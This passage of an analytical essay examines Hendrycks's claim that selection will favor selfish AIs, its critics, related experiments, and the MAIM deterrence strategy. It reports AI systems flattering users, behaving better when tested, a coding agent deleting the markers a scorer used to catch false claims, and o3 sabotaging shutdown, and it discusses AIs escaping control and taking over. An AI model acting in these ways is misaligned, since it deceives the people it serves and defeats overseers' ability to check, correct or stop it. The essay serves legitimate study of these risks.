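AIs will also differ in fitness, meaning the rate at which people or other AIs copy them, imitate them or keep them in use. Hendrycks names four traits that could raise it: being useful, merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off, and gaining power.

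Training can favor an AI that appears useful over one that is useful. Suppose people grade an AI's answers to 100 questions and are wrong about five of them. An AI that knows all the answers and gives them honestly scores 95, while one that tells the graders what they believe scores 100, so the training favors the second. An AI can also become hard to switch off without planning to, because a company has built its daily operations around it.

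Being useful is a good trait, and it may matter more than the other three. The browser example ends well in this respect, since users abandoned Internet Explorer partly because of its reputation for poor security.

### "Never break the law" and "don't get caught breaking the law"

Hendrycks argues that selfish AIs will often have the advantage because they have more options. He imagines companies giving their agents goals and constraints. A responsible company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that is profitable. It may obey the law nearly all the time and still do better overall because of the few times it doesn't.

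Suppose an illegal shortcut would earn a company $1 million, with a 5 percent chance of a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, so the agent with the weaker constraint takes the shortcut and gains $500,000 on average. If regulators raised the chance of a fine to 20 percent, the expected fine would be $2 million and both agents would obey the law. An agent that still believed the chance was 5 percent would lose $1 million on average. The weaker constraint is therefore an advantage only where enforcement is weak and the agent estimates the chance of a fine accurately.

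Hendrycks's wording of the constraint accounts for the size of fines. He also expects AIs to become very good at judging when they can get away with something. His example is Volkswagen, whose software detected emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them. An AI that could tell when its developers were testing it might similarly behave better during the tests.

### The Price equation

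George Price published a general equation for selection in 1970. Hendrycks relies on it but does not write it out:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i | A type of agent in the present generation |
| zᵢ | The value of the trait for type i |
| z̄ and Δz̄ | The average of the trait in the population, and the change in that average by the next generation |
| wᵢ | The fitness of type i: how many agents in the next generation descend from each agent of that type |
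| w̄ | The average fitness in the population |
| Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) | The covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if agents with more of the trait spread faster |
| Δzᵢ | The average difference in the trait between an agent of type i and its descendants |
| E( ) | The average over all agents in the present generation |

The covariance term measures selection. The other term on the right-hand side measures changes between an agent and its descendants, including any corrections developers make.

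The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 10 percent of agents are weakly constrained, like the agent that only avoids getting caught, and that these spread 1.2 times as fast per generation as the others. Let z be 1 for a weakly constrained agent and 0 for any other, so that z̄ is the weakly constrained share. Then:

- Average fitness is 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.02.
- The covariance is the average of w times z, minus w̄ times z̄: 0.12 − 1.02 × 0.10 = 0.018.
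- If every descendant keeps its ancestor's constraints, the other term is zero.
- The share therefore rises by 0.018 / 1.02, or about 1.8 percentage points, to 11.8 percent.

The population starts with one weakly constrained agent for every nine others, and that ratio grows by a factor of 1.2 in each generation. Weakly constrained agents make up 49.8 percent of the population after twelve generations and more than half after thirteen.

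Suppose developers give strict constraints to 15 percent of the new weakly constrained agents in the first generation. Δz for the weakly constrained type is then −0.15, and the correction term is 0.10 × 1.2 × (−0.15) = −0.018. This cancels the covariance, so the share stays at 10 percent.

If developers correct the same fraction in every generation, the share settles at a level that depends on how large the fraction is.

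| Weakly constrained agents corrected per generation | Their share in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 15% | 10% |
| 17% or more | 0% |

Fines and wary customers could also remove the advantage of weakly constrained agents. If these agents spread only 0.9 times as fast as the others, the covariance would be −0.009 and the weakly constrained agents' share would fall to 9.1 percent after one generation, even without corrections.

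All of these cases have variation, differences in fitness and at least some resemblance between generations, so they meet the Lewontin conditions and selection occurs. Hendrycks writes that once these conditions hold, only the intensity of selection remains in question. The example suggests that the conditions also leave open which trait selection favors and whether correction is strong enough to stop it.

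In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version of the conditions, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The trait must help cause the difference in fitness, so the conditions are not met if weakly constrained agents spread only because the company selling them has more salespeople. Descendants must also retain the trait without a bias toward changing it in a particular direction. Steady correction by developers is arguably such a bias. If so, the stricter conditions no longer guarantee that weak constraints will spread where developers correct their AIs consistently.

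### Why correction might weaken

Developers can correct only the agents they recognize. If they could recognize a tenth of the weakly constrained agents, correcting all of those would still leave weakly constrained agents with a long-run share of 40 percent. Selection would also favor the agents they missed, so the fraction they could recognize would probably shrink. Hendrycks similarly argues that although societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations, both survive because some people behave badly only when they expect to get away with it.

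He also describes a feedback loop in which each premise would make the other more likely to hold. People may correct selfish AIs less because the AIs persuade their overseers to grant them more freedom, or become so useful that nobody wants to interfere with them. In the example above, a drop in the correction rate from 15 to 5 percent would eventually raise the weakly constrained share from 10 to 70 percent.

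Speed makes this loop harder to stop. Selection depends on the number of generations, and Hendrycks imagines AIs that modify themselves thousands of times an hour. Thirteen generations would take 13 years if developers released one a year, but less than a minute at a thousand an hour. A steady market advantage could hardly drive selection that fast, though, because a company needs time to notice that one agent earns more than another before it makes more copies. Selection could run at full speed only if AIs judged and copied other AIs without waiting for people.

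### Reciprocity and trade

Evolution has also produced a good deal of cooperation. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, and people often help strangers. Hendrycks examines the main explanations for this behavior and expects most of them to hold among AIs but not between AIs and humans.

Direct reciprocity means helping someone who is likely to return the favor. If helping takes 1 unit of effort and the returned favor is worth 5, helping is worthwhile as long as the chance that the favor will be returned is above 20 percent. If the returned favor is worth only half a unit, helping is never worthwhile. Hendrycks expects favors from people to lose their value to AIs as AIs overtake people, and compares our position to that of ravens, with which people rarely cooperate. Indirect reciprocity works through reputation, since others are more willing to help someone known to be helpful.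 It would protect people only if the AIs whose opinions mattered cared how an AI treated humans.

In the slides, Hendrycks treats commerce in the same way and expects AIs to gain less from trading with people as they advance. Economists would point out that trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. That is a fair objection to the idea that trade must end, but people might still not earn enough from trade to live on.

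### Hamilton's rule

Kin selection explains why animals help their relatives, which are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favors a gene for helping if

r × b > c

where *r* is the relatedness between the helper and the one it helps, *b* is the benefit to the one it helps, and *c* is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2 and first cousins 1/8. Suppose helping costs one offspring and gives the relative three more. For a sibling, 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost, so selection favors helping. For a cousin, 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, so it does not.

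The rule is equivalent to *c*/*b* < *r*, so the ratio of cost to benefit must be less than relatedness. Hendrycks writes that kin selection happens only when the cost-benefit ratio is "greater than relatedness", which appears to reverse the inequality. In the sibling example the ratio is 1/3 and relatedness is 1/2, so his wording would wrongly rule out helping.

Hendrycks's wording is probably a slip, because his conclusion that humans and AIs will not meet the condition follows from the correct rule and not from the one he states. If their relatedness is close to zero, nearly any ratio of cost to benefit would exceed it, so by his wording they would almost always meet the condition. In the slides, he says that kin selection fails if the cost of altruism outweighs the similarity between kin. This has the inequality the right way round but leaves out the benefit.

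Under the corrected rule, if relatedness is 0.001, kin selection would favor an AI helping people only if the help benefited them more than 1,000 times as much as it harmed the AI. Hendrycks says that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. He adds that AIs will have much more in common with one another than with us, so kin selection may lead them to favor their own kind over humans.

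### Groups and morality

Group selection favors traits that help a whole group succeed, even if they disadvantage individual members. A group of AIs and humans might outcompete other groups if its members cooperated well, but Hendrycks thinks a group of only AIs would do even better.

Replacing an AI with a less accurate person can make a group's majority votes less accurate. If three AIs each judge a question correctly 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right 97.2 percent of the time. If a person who is right 60 percent of the time replaces one of them, the figure falls to 91.8 percent. People would be worth including if they caught errors that the AIs tended to make together, and such shared errors are quite possible for AIs with similar training. Hendrycks accepts that groups of people and AIs may do best at first, but not once AIs are better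 at nearly everything. Competition between groups can also make their members harsher toward outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, often help members of their own troop and viciously attack other troops.

A more hopeful idea is that highly intelligent AIs will discover what is right and act on it. Hendrycks says this requires three things to be true:

- Moral claims can be true or false, and reasoning can show which they are.
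- The true ones are good for humans when AIs apply them.
- AIs that know them will act on them.

Someone who was 70 percent confident in each, and thought them independent, should be only 34 percent confident in all three. (The same caution applies to Hendrycks's own argument, which also needs more than one uncertain premise to hold at once.)

He finds the second assumption especially doubtful. Utilitarians want to maximize the total wellbeing of beings that can feel. An AI that agreed might decide that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with digital minds that produce more pleasure. An AI that followed Kant might never lie to people or kill them, yet do nothing to help them live well. John Rawls asked people to design a fair society without knowing what place they would have in it. People who try this seldom consider that they might be cows, and AIs could leave out humans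 in the same way.

Hendrycks has more hope for incentives, artificial consciences and alliances of cooperative AIs, all of which people would have to set up deliberately.

### Fitness convergence

If AIs can edit their own values, selection could act on what they ultimately care about. Some AIs might come to value their own fitness directly, and Hendrycks expects these to outcompete AIs that also care about beauty, friendship or human welfare. Over time, the surviving AIs would come to value only fitness, an outcome he calls fitness convergence. This extends Bostrom's worry about the loss of music and play to every value that does not help an AI spread.

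Many writers on AI risk rely instead on instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals will seek the same means, such as money or power. An AI that wants to make paperclips would seek power to make more of them, and would go on wanting paperclips. Under fitness convergence, the paperclip goal would die out. Hendrycks thinks an AI with that goal would do badly among rivals that did not waste resources on it.

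An AI that maximized its fitness would not always look power-hungry. It might give resources to new AIs that resembled it, or sacrifice itself to save them, because either could spread its information further than hoarding power would.

Fitness convergence is the most speculative part of the argument. An AI that cares about something other than fitness has good reason not to rewrite itself to pursue fitness, because it would then stop pursuing what it now cares about. Some AIs would have to change by accident, by design or through poor judgment before selection could favor them. An AI could also keep its values and compete just as hard for now, as Hanson's colonists might expand at full speed and build their civilization later. Selection would do little to favor a true fitness maximizer over such an AI. Its values would be at risk mainly if it changed along the way, or if acting on them always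 put it too far behind its competitors.

### Who would win the race

The 2023 overview concludes that if competition leads companies and states to hand power to selfish AIs, the AIs will win the race rather than any company or state. Humans would become a second-class species, dependent on what AIs choose to do as gorillas now depend on humans. This could happen even if the AIs did not hate anyone. Most people have nothing against gorillas, but gorillas are still in danger of extinction.

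In the forum post's model, a state may race even against a rival that has stopped, because it hopes to win a valuable prize. If natural selection favors AIs and they end up with the prize, neither state gains by winning. The race then becomes a stag hunt, in which both states would do better to stop together.

Selection takes many generations, so a company might earn large profits, or a government enjoy a military lead, for years before losing control. Leaders who cared mainly about those years would have reason to keep racing even if they accepted every step of Hendrycks's argument. *The Selfish Machine*, a critique in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, questions whether selection among AIs would have such worrying results.

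## Whether selection really produces selfish AIs

Hendrycks's critics mostly accept that AIs vary, resemble earlier versions and spread at different rates, but they doubt that these conditions are enough to make AIs selfish in a way that would harm people.

### A model with customers in it

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* Economics and evolutionary biology have many such models. Cowen said Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent, and he could not see why Hendrycks had reached such an extreme conclusion without a model. Cowen wanted any model to include two features.

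One objection is that people choose which AIs spread, at least at first. Users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 and recommended it to others, so for a while AIs will evolve to please us. Cowen does not look for ruthlessness when he hires a research assistant, and he doubts that everyone else does, though some people may want ruthless agents.

His other feature is the contract between a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. If a taxi owner charges a driver a fixed daily fee and lets the driver keep the fares, the driver gains from every extra hour of work, so the owner does not need to watch. This works best if the driver is risk-neutral, meaning that the driver values a gamble at its average payoff. A risk-averse driver would prefer a guaranteed wage, and would then shirk a little. Cowen thinks that people could manage AIs in a similar way, and that they would stop investing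 in AIs that shirked altogether.

The Price equation takes the fitness of each type as given, so it does not answer Cowen's question about where that fitness comes from. His first feature, selection for pleasing people, is easy to add, but it protects people only if they can tell what is good for them. Suppose a flattering assistant gets 20 percent more recommendations than a candid one from users who do not notice the flattery, and no recommendations from users who do. The flattering assistant spreads faster as long as fewer than one in six users notice.

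Contracts have a similar weakness. They require a result people can measure and a reward that the AI values and people can withhold. It is unclear what it would mean for an AI to keep the fares, and an AI with no property cannot pay a fine.

Cowen's main complaint still seems right. Whether selfish AIs spread depends on how people choose and how much they notice, and the paper has no estimate of either. Cowen also thought its discussion of incentives relied too much on odd anecdotes, such as a dog that pushed children into the Seine so it could rescue them.

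### Dogs and their breeders

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base their objection on human choice. They point out in *The Selfish Machine* that dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet most breeds are meek because people kill biting dogs or keep them from breeding. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Today's AIs are domesticated by that standard, since companies decide which models to build, release and retire. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild.

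Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing what he means by "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses a minimal definition, which covers dog breeding, to show that selection applies to AIs. He then predicts selfishness from cases such as lions, where no one chooses which animals breed. Their objection is strong, and it fits the earlier example of weakly constrained agents, in which the same three conditions led to opposite results depending on fitness and correction.

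Domesticated does not mean safe. An army could breed AIs to kill, as people have bred dogs to fight. But even a hostile government would want weapons that obey it, and Boudry and Friederich see little demand for an AI that puts its own survival first. They think selfishness could still evolve under certain conditions:

- AIs copy themselves without human supervision, like animals that escape and go feral.
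- The copies differ in ways that later copies inherit.
- They compete with one another for resources such as money and computing time.
- The competition lasts for many generations.

Someone could set up such a contest on purpose, or AIs could escape by accident. Even then, very intelligent AIs might plan their own changes instead of leaving them to trial and error. Friederich still worries about other routes to catastrophe.

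One objection is that competition between companies will weaken the breeders' control. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became much safer despite competition, because passengers, the public and regulators insisted on it. They accept that AI has far more uses than a reactor, and so more ways to fail, and that its developers understand it less. They add that breeders always worked without understanding heredity, and that potato growers sometimes produced poisonous varieties by accident. This example is less reassuring than they seem to intend, because the potatoes could make people sick even though they were not selfish and nobody had selected for poison.

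### What a breeder can see

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the question in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This is nearly the same distinction, but they think AI is moving toward the ecosystem scenario. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want AI reproduction to stay under "absolute and complete" central human control.

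Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes and answers their objections to the comparison with dogs. They say that hobbyists, users and competitors can all copy and modify models whose parameters are public, which looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that dog breeding was never centralized either, and that people who want different things are less likely to produce a single selfish type. They also say that a company may select for docility while a platform later selects the same models for keeping users engaged. Boudry compares this to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive, and attributes the harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution. That may be the right explanation, but accepting it concedes much of the practical worry, because competition could still fill the market with harmful AIs.

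Another objection is that developers select AIs for abilities that could let them escape control, whereas farmers select cows for milk, which does not make cows harder to control. Boudry replies that chess programs play better than any grandmaster and are as easy to control as ever. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it is weak evidence about how easy it will be to control agents that can use computers and spend money.

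Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders of complex AIs can judge only outward behavior, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but says the same was true of all breeding until recently.

A 2025 experiment shows how outward behavior can mislead a breeder. Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model modify one of them, and tests the result on programming problems. Its best agent's score on one benchmark rose from 20 to 50 percent. Müller and colleagues think such methods are gradually getting closer to an ecosystem, while Boudry points out that people chose the tests. In a side experiment, Zhang's team tried to reduce the agents' false claims to have used software tools.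 One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the scoring program used to detect such claims.

That experiment selected between agents, though they all ran on existing language models and people had set the criterion. The selection still rewarded an agent that only appeared to have improved. The researchers noticed, so they could discard the agent. If they hadn't, they would have used it to produce later agents.

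The clearest evidence about selection without a breeder comes from much simpler software. In Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, and then programs that exploited the parasites. Nobody had selected for either. This supports the prediction about feral AIs, though the programs in Tierra didn't interact with people.

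Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which current AIs copied themselves, in some cases by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution. Selection could not act on perfect copies, because they would not differ from one another, but copying is one of the conditions for going feral. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable thresholds so that regulators can tell when an AI system has become able to evolve.

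If AIs did go feral, imperfect attempts to remove them would favor those hardest to remove, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues about this but expects a long arms race, as with computer viruses, rather than the end of humanity. They all support banning the release of self-replicating agents.

### From taking a job to telling lies

Hendrycks counts even taking over a person's job as selfish, so the word applies to ordinary products. Boudry and Friederich observe that one could equally say cocker spaniels' genes manipulate people by producing floppy ears. This would not be strictly wrong, but it would add nothing to the explanation that people like floppy ears.

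An AI may replace a company's translators by doing nothing more than translating. The claim that selection will also make such AIs deceptive requires evidence that deceptive ones would spread faster than honest ones. Owners have reason to replace an agent that lies to them about the accounts, because it costs them money, but one that lies to their customers may earn them money, at least until the customers find out. Competition therefore supports the prediction that AIs will deceive outsiders more strongly than it supports the prediction that they will turn on their owners.

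Claims about power also need a separate argument. A company may give an agent access to its bank account because the agent is useful. This gives the agent more power, but the company can revoke the access unless the agent resists or the company has come to depend on the agent.

Evidence for Hendrycks's argument would have to show selection between models or agents, meaning that those with a harmful trait spread faster, their successors inherit it, and people do not remove it. Training a single model can create such a trait, and people's choices can make it spread, but neither is enough on its own.

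*Moloch's Bargain*, the experiment with simulated audiences, tests the first part. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social-media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people each chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the majority's choice. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table shows the share of messages that an AI judge found to contain harmful content before and after that training.

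| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behavior on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

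Harmful content usually became more common, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. But most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and Llama spread less disinformation on social media while becoming more popular there. The paper's headline figures for sales and deceptive marketing also appear to come from two different training runs.

Dishonesty does not explain most of Llama's success in sales. After this training, it won about 559 of every 1,000 contests against its untrained version, while only about 3 more pitches per 1,000 misrepresented the product. Real people also preferred its pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. Training for approval can therefore make a model somewhat less honest as a side effect, even when most of its advantage comes from something else. However, the simulated customers chose only between pitches from versions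 of the same model, not between competing companies' AIs.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) concludes that deception wins when agents evolve. But its baseline tests, in which agents bid against each other without selection or training, suggest that the agents that lie most are not necessarily the fittest. The agents often deceived without permission. Telling GPT-5 that deception was allowed raised the density of its deception from 0.64 to 0.78, on a scale with a maximum of 1, but did not help it win. In longer negotiations, a group of high-performing models won 80 percent of the time when the rules did not mention deception and 66 percent when they allowed it.

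Selection can even favor generosity. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents decide how much of their wealth to give one another, with recipients getting twice what the giver gave up. After each generation the richer half survived, and new agents learned from the survivors' strategies. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over ten generations, while groups running on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash did not.

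Every agent in a group used the same model, so this is selection between strategies. The rules were the same for all groups, so the result depended heavily on the model the agents started with. Hendrycks could accept this result fairly easily, because he expects AIs to cooperate with one another. None of these agents had to choose whether to be generous to people.

### Survival without a survival instinct

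The computer scientist Yann LeCun has a different objection. He argues that AIs never went through natural selection and so "did not need to evolve a survival instinct". Boudry quotes the passage in his summary of *The Selfish Machine*. LeCun thinks that developers can build intelligent AIs that have no wish to survive, even though the two traits go together in animals. *Instrumental succession*, a paper from August 2026, similarly warns against assuming that advanced AIs will behave like living things, because AIs, unlike humans, are products of engineering rather than evolution.

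LeCun is probably right that today's AIs inherited no survival instinct from evolution. But Hendrycks's argument is about what may happen later, and an AI could act to preserve itself for other reasons. It might need to keep running to finish a task, or it might imitate the people whose writing it learned from.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested this in 2025. It gave models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow itself to be shut down, it sabotaged the shutdown in 7. Researchers at Google DeepMind then explicitly told the models that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the sabotage stopped.

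A clearer instruction would not remove an animal's fear of death, so these results look more like a conflict between tasks than a survival instinct. They are at most a side effect of training within one model, and no population of AIs evolved. Boudry thinks apparent deception in language models has a similar explanation, since they imitate deceptive humans and have no interests of their own. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AIs leverage over people however it arises. This seems right about the danger, but it does not show that selection is the cause. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did real harm without any apparent wish to survive.

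People can also keep an AI running whether or not it wants to survive. If users like being flattered, a company may keep the model that flatters them and train the next one to be similar. So Boudry goes too far in saying that a deployed model's future spread does not depend at all on how well it deceives anyone.

### Flattery and the return of GPT-4o

Hendrycks predicted in 2023 that training on human approval could produce "yes man" AIs, which tell users what they want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy. In a 2025 study, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again. Human choice would therefore give a flattering model an advantage wherever users decide which models survive.

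OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

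The thumbs-up ratings were used for training within one model. The trial was closer to selection between models, since users compared two versions and the one they liked was released to the public. Both favored flattery, as Hendrycks would expect. OpenAI then acted as a breeder and removed the flattering version, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. It acted quickly partly because the flattery was so obvious that users mocked it in public, so milder flattery could last much longer.

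GPT-4o also provided a test of the prediction that AIs will spread if people find them hard to switch off. Hendrycks suggested that some might take on human traits that appeal to our compassion. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, by its count, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

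The protests kept GPT-4o available for about six more months, which modestly supports the prediction. Human choice explains this without supposing that the model was trying to save itself. Some users also had practical reasons to want it back, such as work they had built around its style. Its successor, GPT-5, may also have inherited some of GPT-4o's warmth. About a week after the protests began, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in response to complaints and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. If that is right, users' preferences passed on a trait that most people would welcome.

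OpenAI could retire GPT-4o fairly easily because it had a replacement that most users were happy with. A company that has built its operations around one AI might not have such a replacement.

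## How mutual sabotage is supposed to deter a bid for superintelligence

Nobody can count on being able to shut down a superintelligence, so in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang look for a way to stop states from rushing to build one. They expect each state to hold back, even without trusting its rivals, because those rivals would sabotage any project that threatened them. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

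### Why rivals would want to stop the project

Suppose one state tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. If it succeeds and keeps control of the AI, it can dominate its rivals. If the state loses control, the AI endangers every country. Either outcome threatens the rivals, so they have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The first state can foresee this, which gives it a reason not to try.

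Nuclear weapons normally protect a country from domination, because it could strike back even after a devastating attack. A superintelligence might remove that protection by designing "superweapons", such as a missile defense that could stop retaliation or sensors that could find nuclear submarines. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about the paper, Hendrycks (2025) concedes that undermining nuclear deterrence would be difficult, but he thinks the possibility is enough to alarm other states. Promises would not reassure them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes.

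A rival government that thinks AIs are easy to control should fear domination, and one that thinks they are impossible to control should fear catastrophe. Either fear is a reason for sabotage, but only if the government believes that superintelligence is possible and fairly close rather than hype.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state got 4 by racing alone and 3 if both sides held back. If those numbers are amounts rather than rankings, and a state gets 1 when it races alone and loses its project to sabotage, then racing alone is worth 4 − 3*s* on average, where *s* is the probability that sabotage succeeds. This is less than 3 when *s* is above one third, so sabotage could deter a state even if it would probably fail. The option of sabotage also makes holding back less risky, since a state that does not race can still disrupt one that does.

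### Intelligence recursion

The authors are most worried about intelligence recursion, which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development. Currently, AIs only assist human researchers or do research under their supervision.

Recursion could turn a small lead into a very large one. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another, and automation makes its research ten times as fast while its rival's speed stays the same. Six months later, the leading country would be five years ahead, measured at the old pace. Hendrycks and Khoja use this argument to answer critics who doubt that either the United States or China could pull far ahead when their AIs are only months apart.

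Recursion could also make a loss of control more likely, because people would give AIs wide freedom to design their successors and supervise them very little. Even the country's allies would have reason to worry. Recursion therefore brings both dangers that motivate sabotage, and could do so soon after it starts.

Rivals would still need enough time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months to years between the start of recursion and superintelligence. They are replying to the critic David Abecassis, who argues that the gap could be days or weeks. If he is right, they suggest, states could agree on an earlier limit with a wider safety margin.

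An earlier limit may still be useful. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but this is not recursion by the authors' definition because people still direct the research. If only one country had such a speed-up, a six-month lead would grow to a year in six months, and its rival might feel threatened well before research became fully autonomous.

### From espionage to physical attack

The paper arranges possible attacks on an "escalation ladder", from the least to the most provocative.

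| Step | What a state might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spy on AI developers' staff, communications and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Steal models, or secretly make training go badly |
| Overt sabotage | Launch cyberattacks that visibly disable data centers or their power supply |
| Physical attack | Strike data centers or the power plants that serve them |
| Wider conflict | Attack many data centers at once, or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

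*Superintelligence Strategy* cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear enrichment program, as a precedent for covert sabotage. Training a large model is unpredictable even without interference, so a developer might mistake sabotage for bad luck. The paper describes physical attacks as probably unnecessary, but includes them because some leaders may see one country's dominance, or a runaway AI, as worse than the consequences of a strike.

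A state could try to protect its project by putting the data center underground. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that building it would take three to five times as long as usual and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage by rival states, so "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests formal understandings against fortifying data centers. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly limited missile defenses in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty so that each side would remain vulnerable to the other's weapons. Hendrycks recommends security that can keep out terrorists and disloyal employees, and considers protection against a superpower much less important.

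### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

If a country mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war, MAIM could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that states explain their escalation ladders in advance, so that each side knows what an attack means and what might come next. It also recommends that states develop better cyberattacks, since a government with no other effective option might resort to missiles.

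The authors also recommend building large data centers far from major cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos during the Cold War. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a Lawfare podcast, Hendrycks explains that an attacker could disable a data center by attacking its power plant, which would be much more provocative if the plant also supplied a city.

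States also need to tell a dangerous project from a data center that only runs chatbots. The authors hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, much as members of the Open Skies Treaty accepted unarmed flights over their territory. A human inspector might learn or leak trade secrets, so they propose using AIs that examine code on site and report only whether the project is within agreed limits. This would also keep rivals from learning how far along the project is. AI inspectors of this kind are still speculative.

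In its most cooperative form, MAIM would replace spying with verification and sabotage with off-switches that several states control jointly. The authors do not want the standoff to last for decades. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz likewise describes deterrence as a possible way to delay superintelligence until people are ready for it.

### Possible outcomes of an American "Manhattan Project"

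Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use a diagram to argue against a US government project to build superintelligence first. They doubt such a project could stay secret, because satellites would spot the data center and people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared. The main paths in the diagram are as follows.

| What China does | What happens next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotages the project | | Escalation |
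| Does not sabotage it, and falls behind | The US loses control of the recursion | Everyone dies |
| Does not sabotage it, and falls behind | The US keeps control and builds a superweapon | The US crushes China |
| Does not sabotage it, and falls behind | The US keeps control but gets no superweapon | Escalation |
| Does not sabotage it, and moves ahead | China loses control of the recursion | Everyone dies |
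| Does not sabotage it, and moves ahead | China keeps control and builds a superweapon | China crushes the US |

The project can cause escalation even if it achieves little, because Beijing would condemn the attempt to dominate China. The authors call extreme escalation the typical outcome but give no probabilities.

Some invented probabilities show how the paths combine. Suppose that the US moves ahead 70 percent of the time if China leaves the project alone, that whoever leads keeps control 80 percent of the time, and that a controlled recursion produces a superweapon half the time and otherwise leads to escalation.

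| Chance that China sabotages the project | US victory | Chinese victory | Everyone dies | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 6% | 10% | 70% |
| 10% | 25% | 11% | 18% | 46% |

With these numbers, sabotage lowers the risk of extinction and raises the risk of conflict between nuclear powers. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how far the conflict escalates, which the diagram does not show.

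The diagram also has no branch in which the winner shares its power or its rival accepts defeat. Advocates of a national project would say this leaves out the result they hope for. The authors reply that China would not wait to find out. Katzke and Futerman had already made a similar argument, and *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* repeats it in AI Frontiers. CAIS funds that magazine and Hendrycks edits it, so the article is not independent support.

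### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

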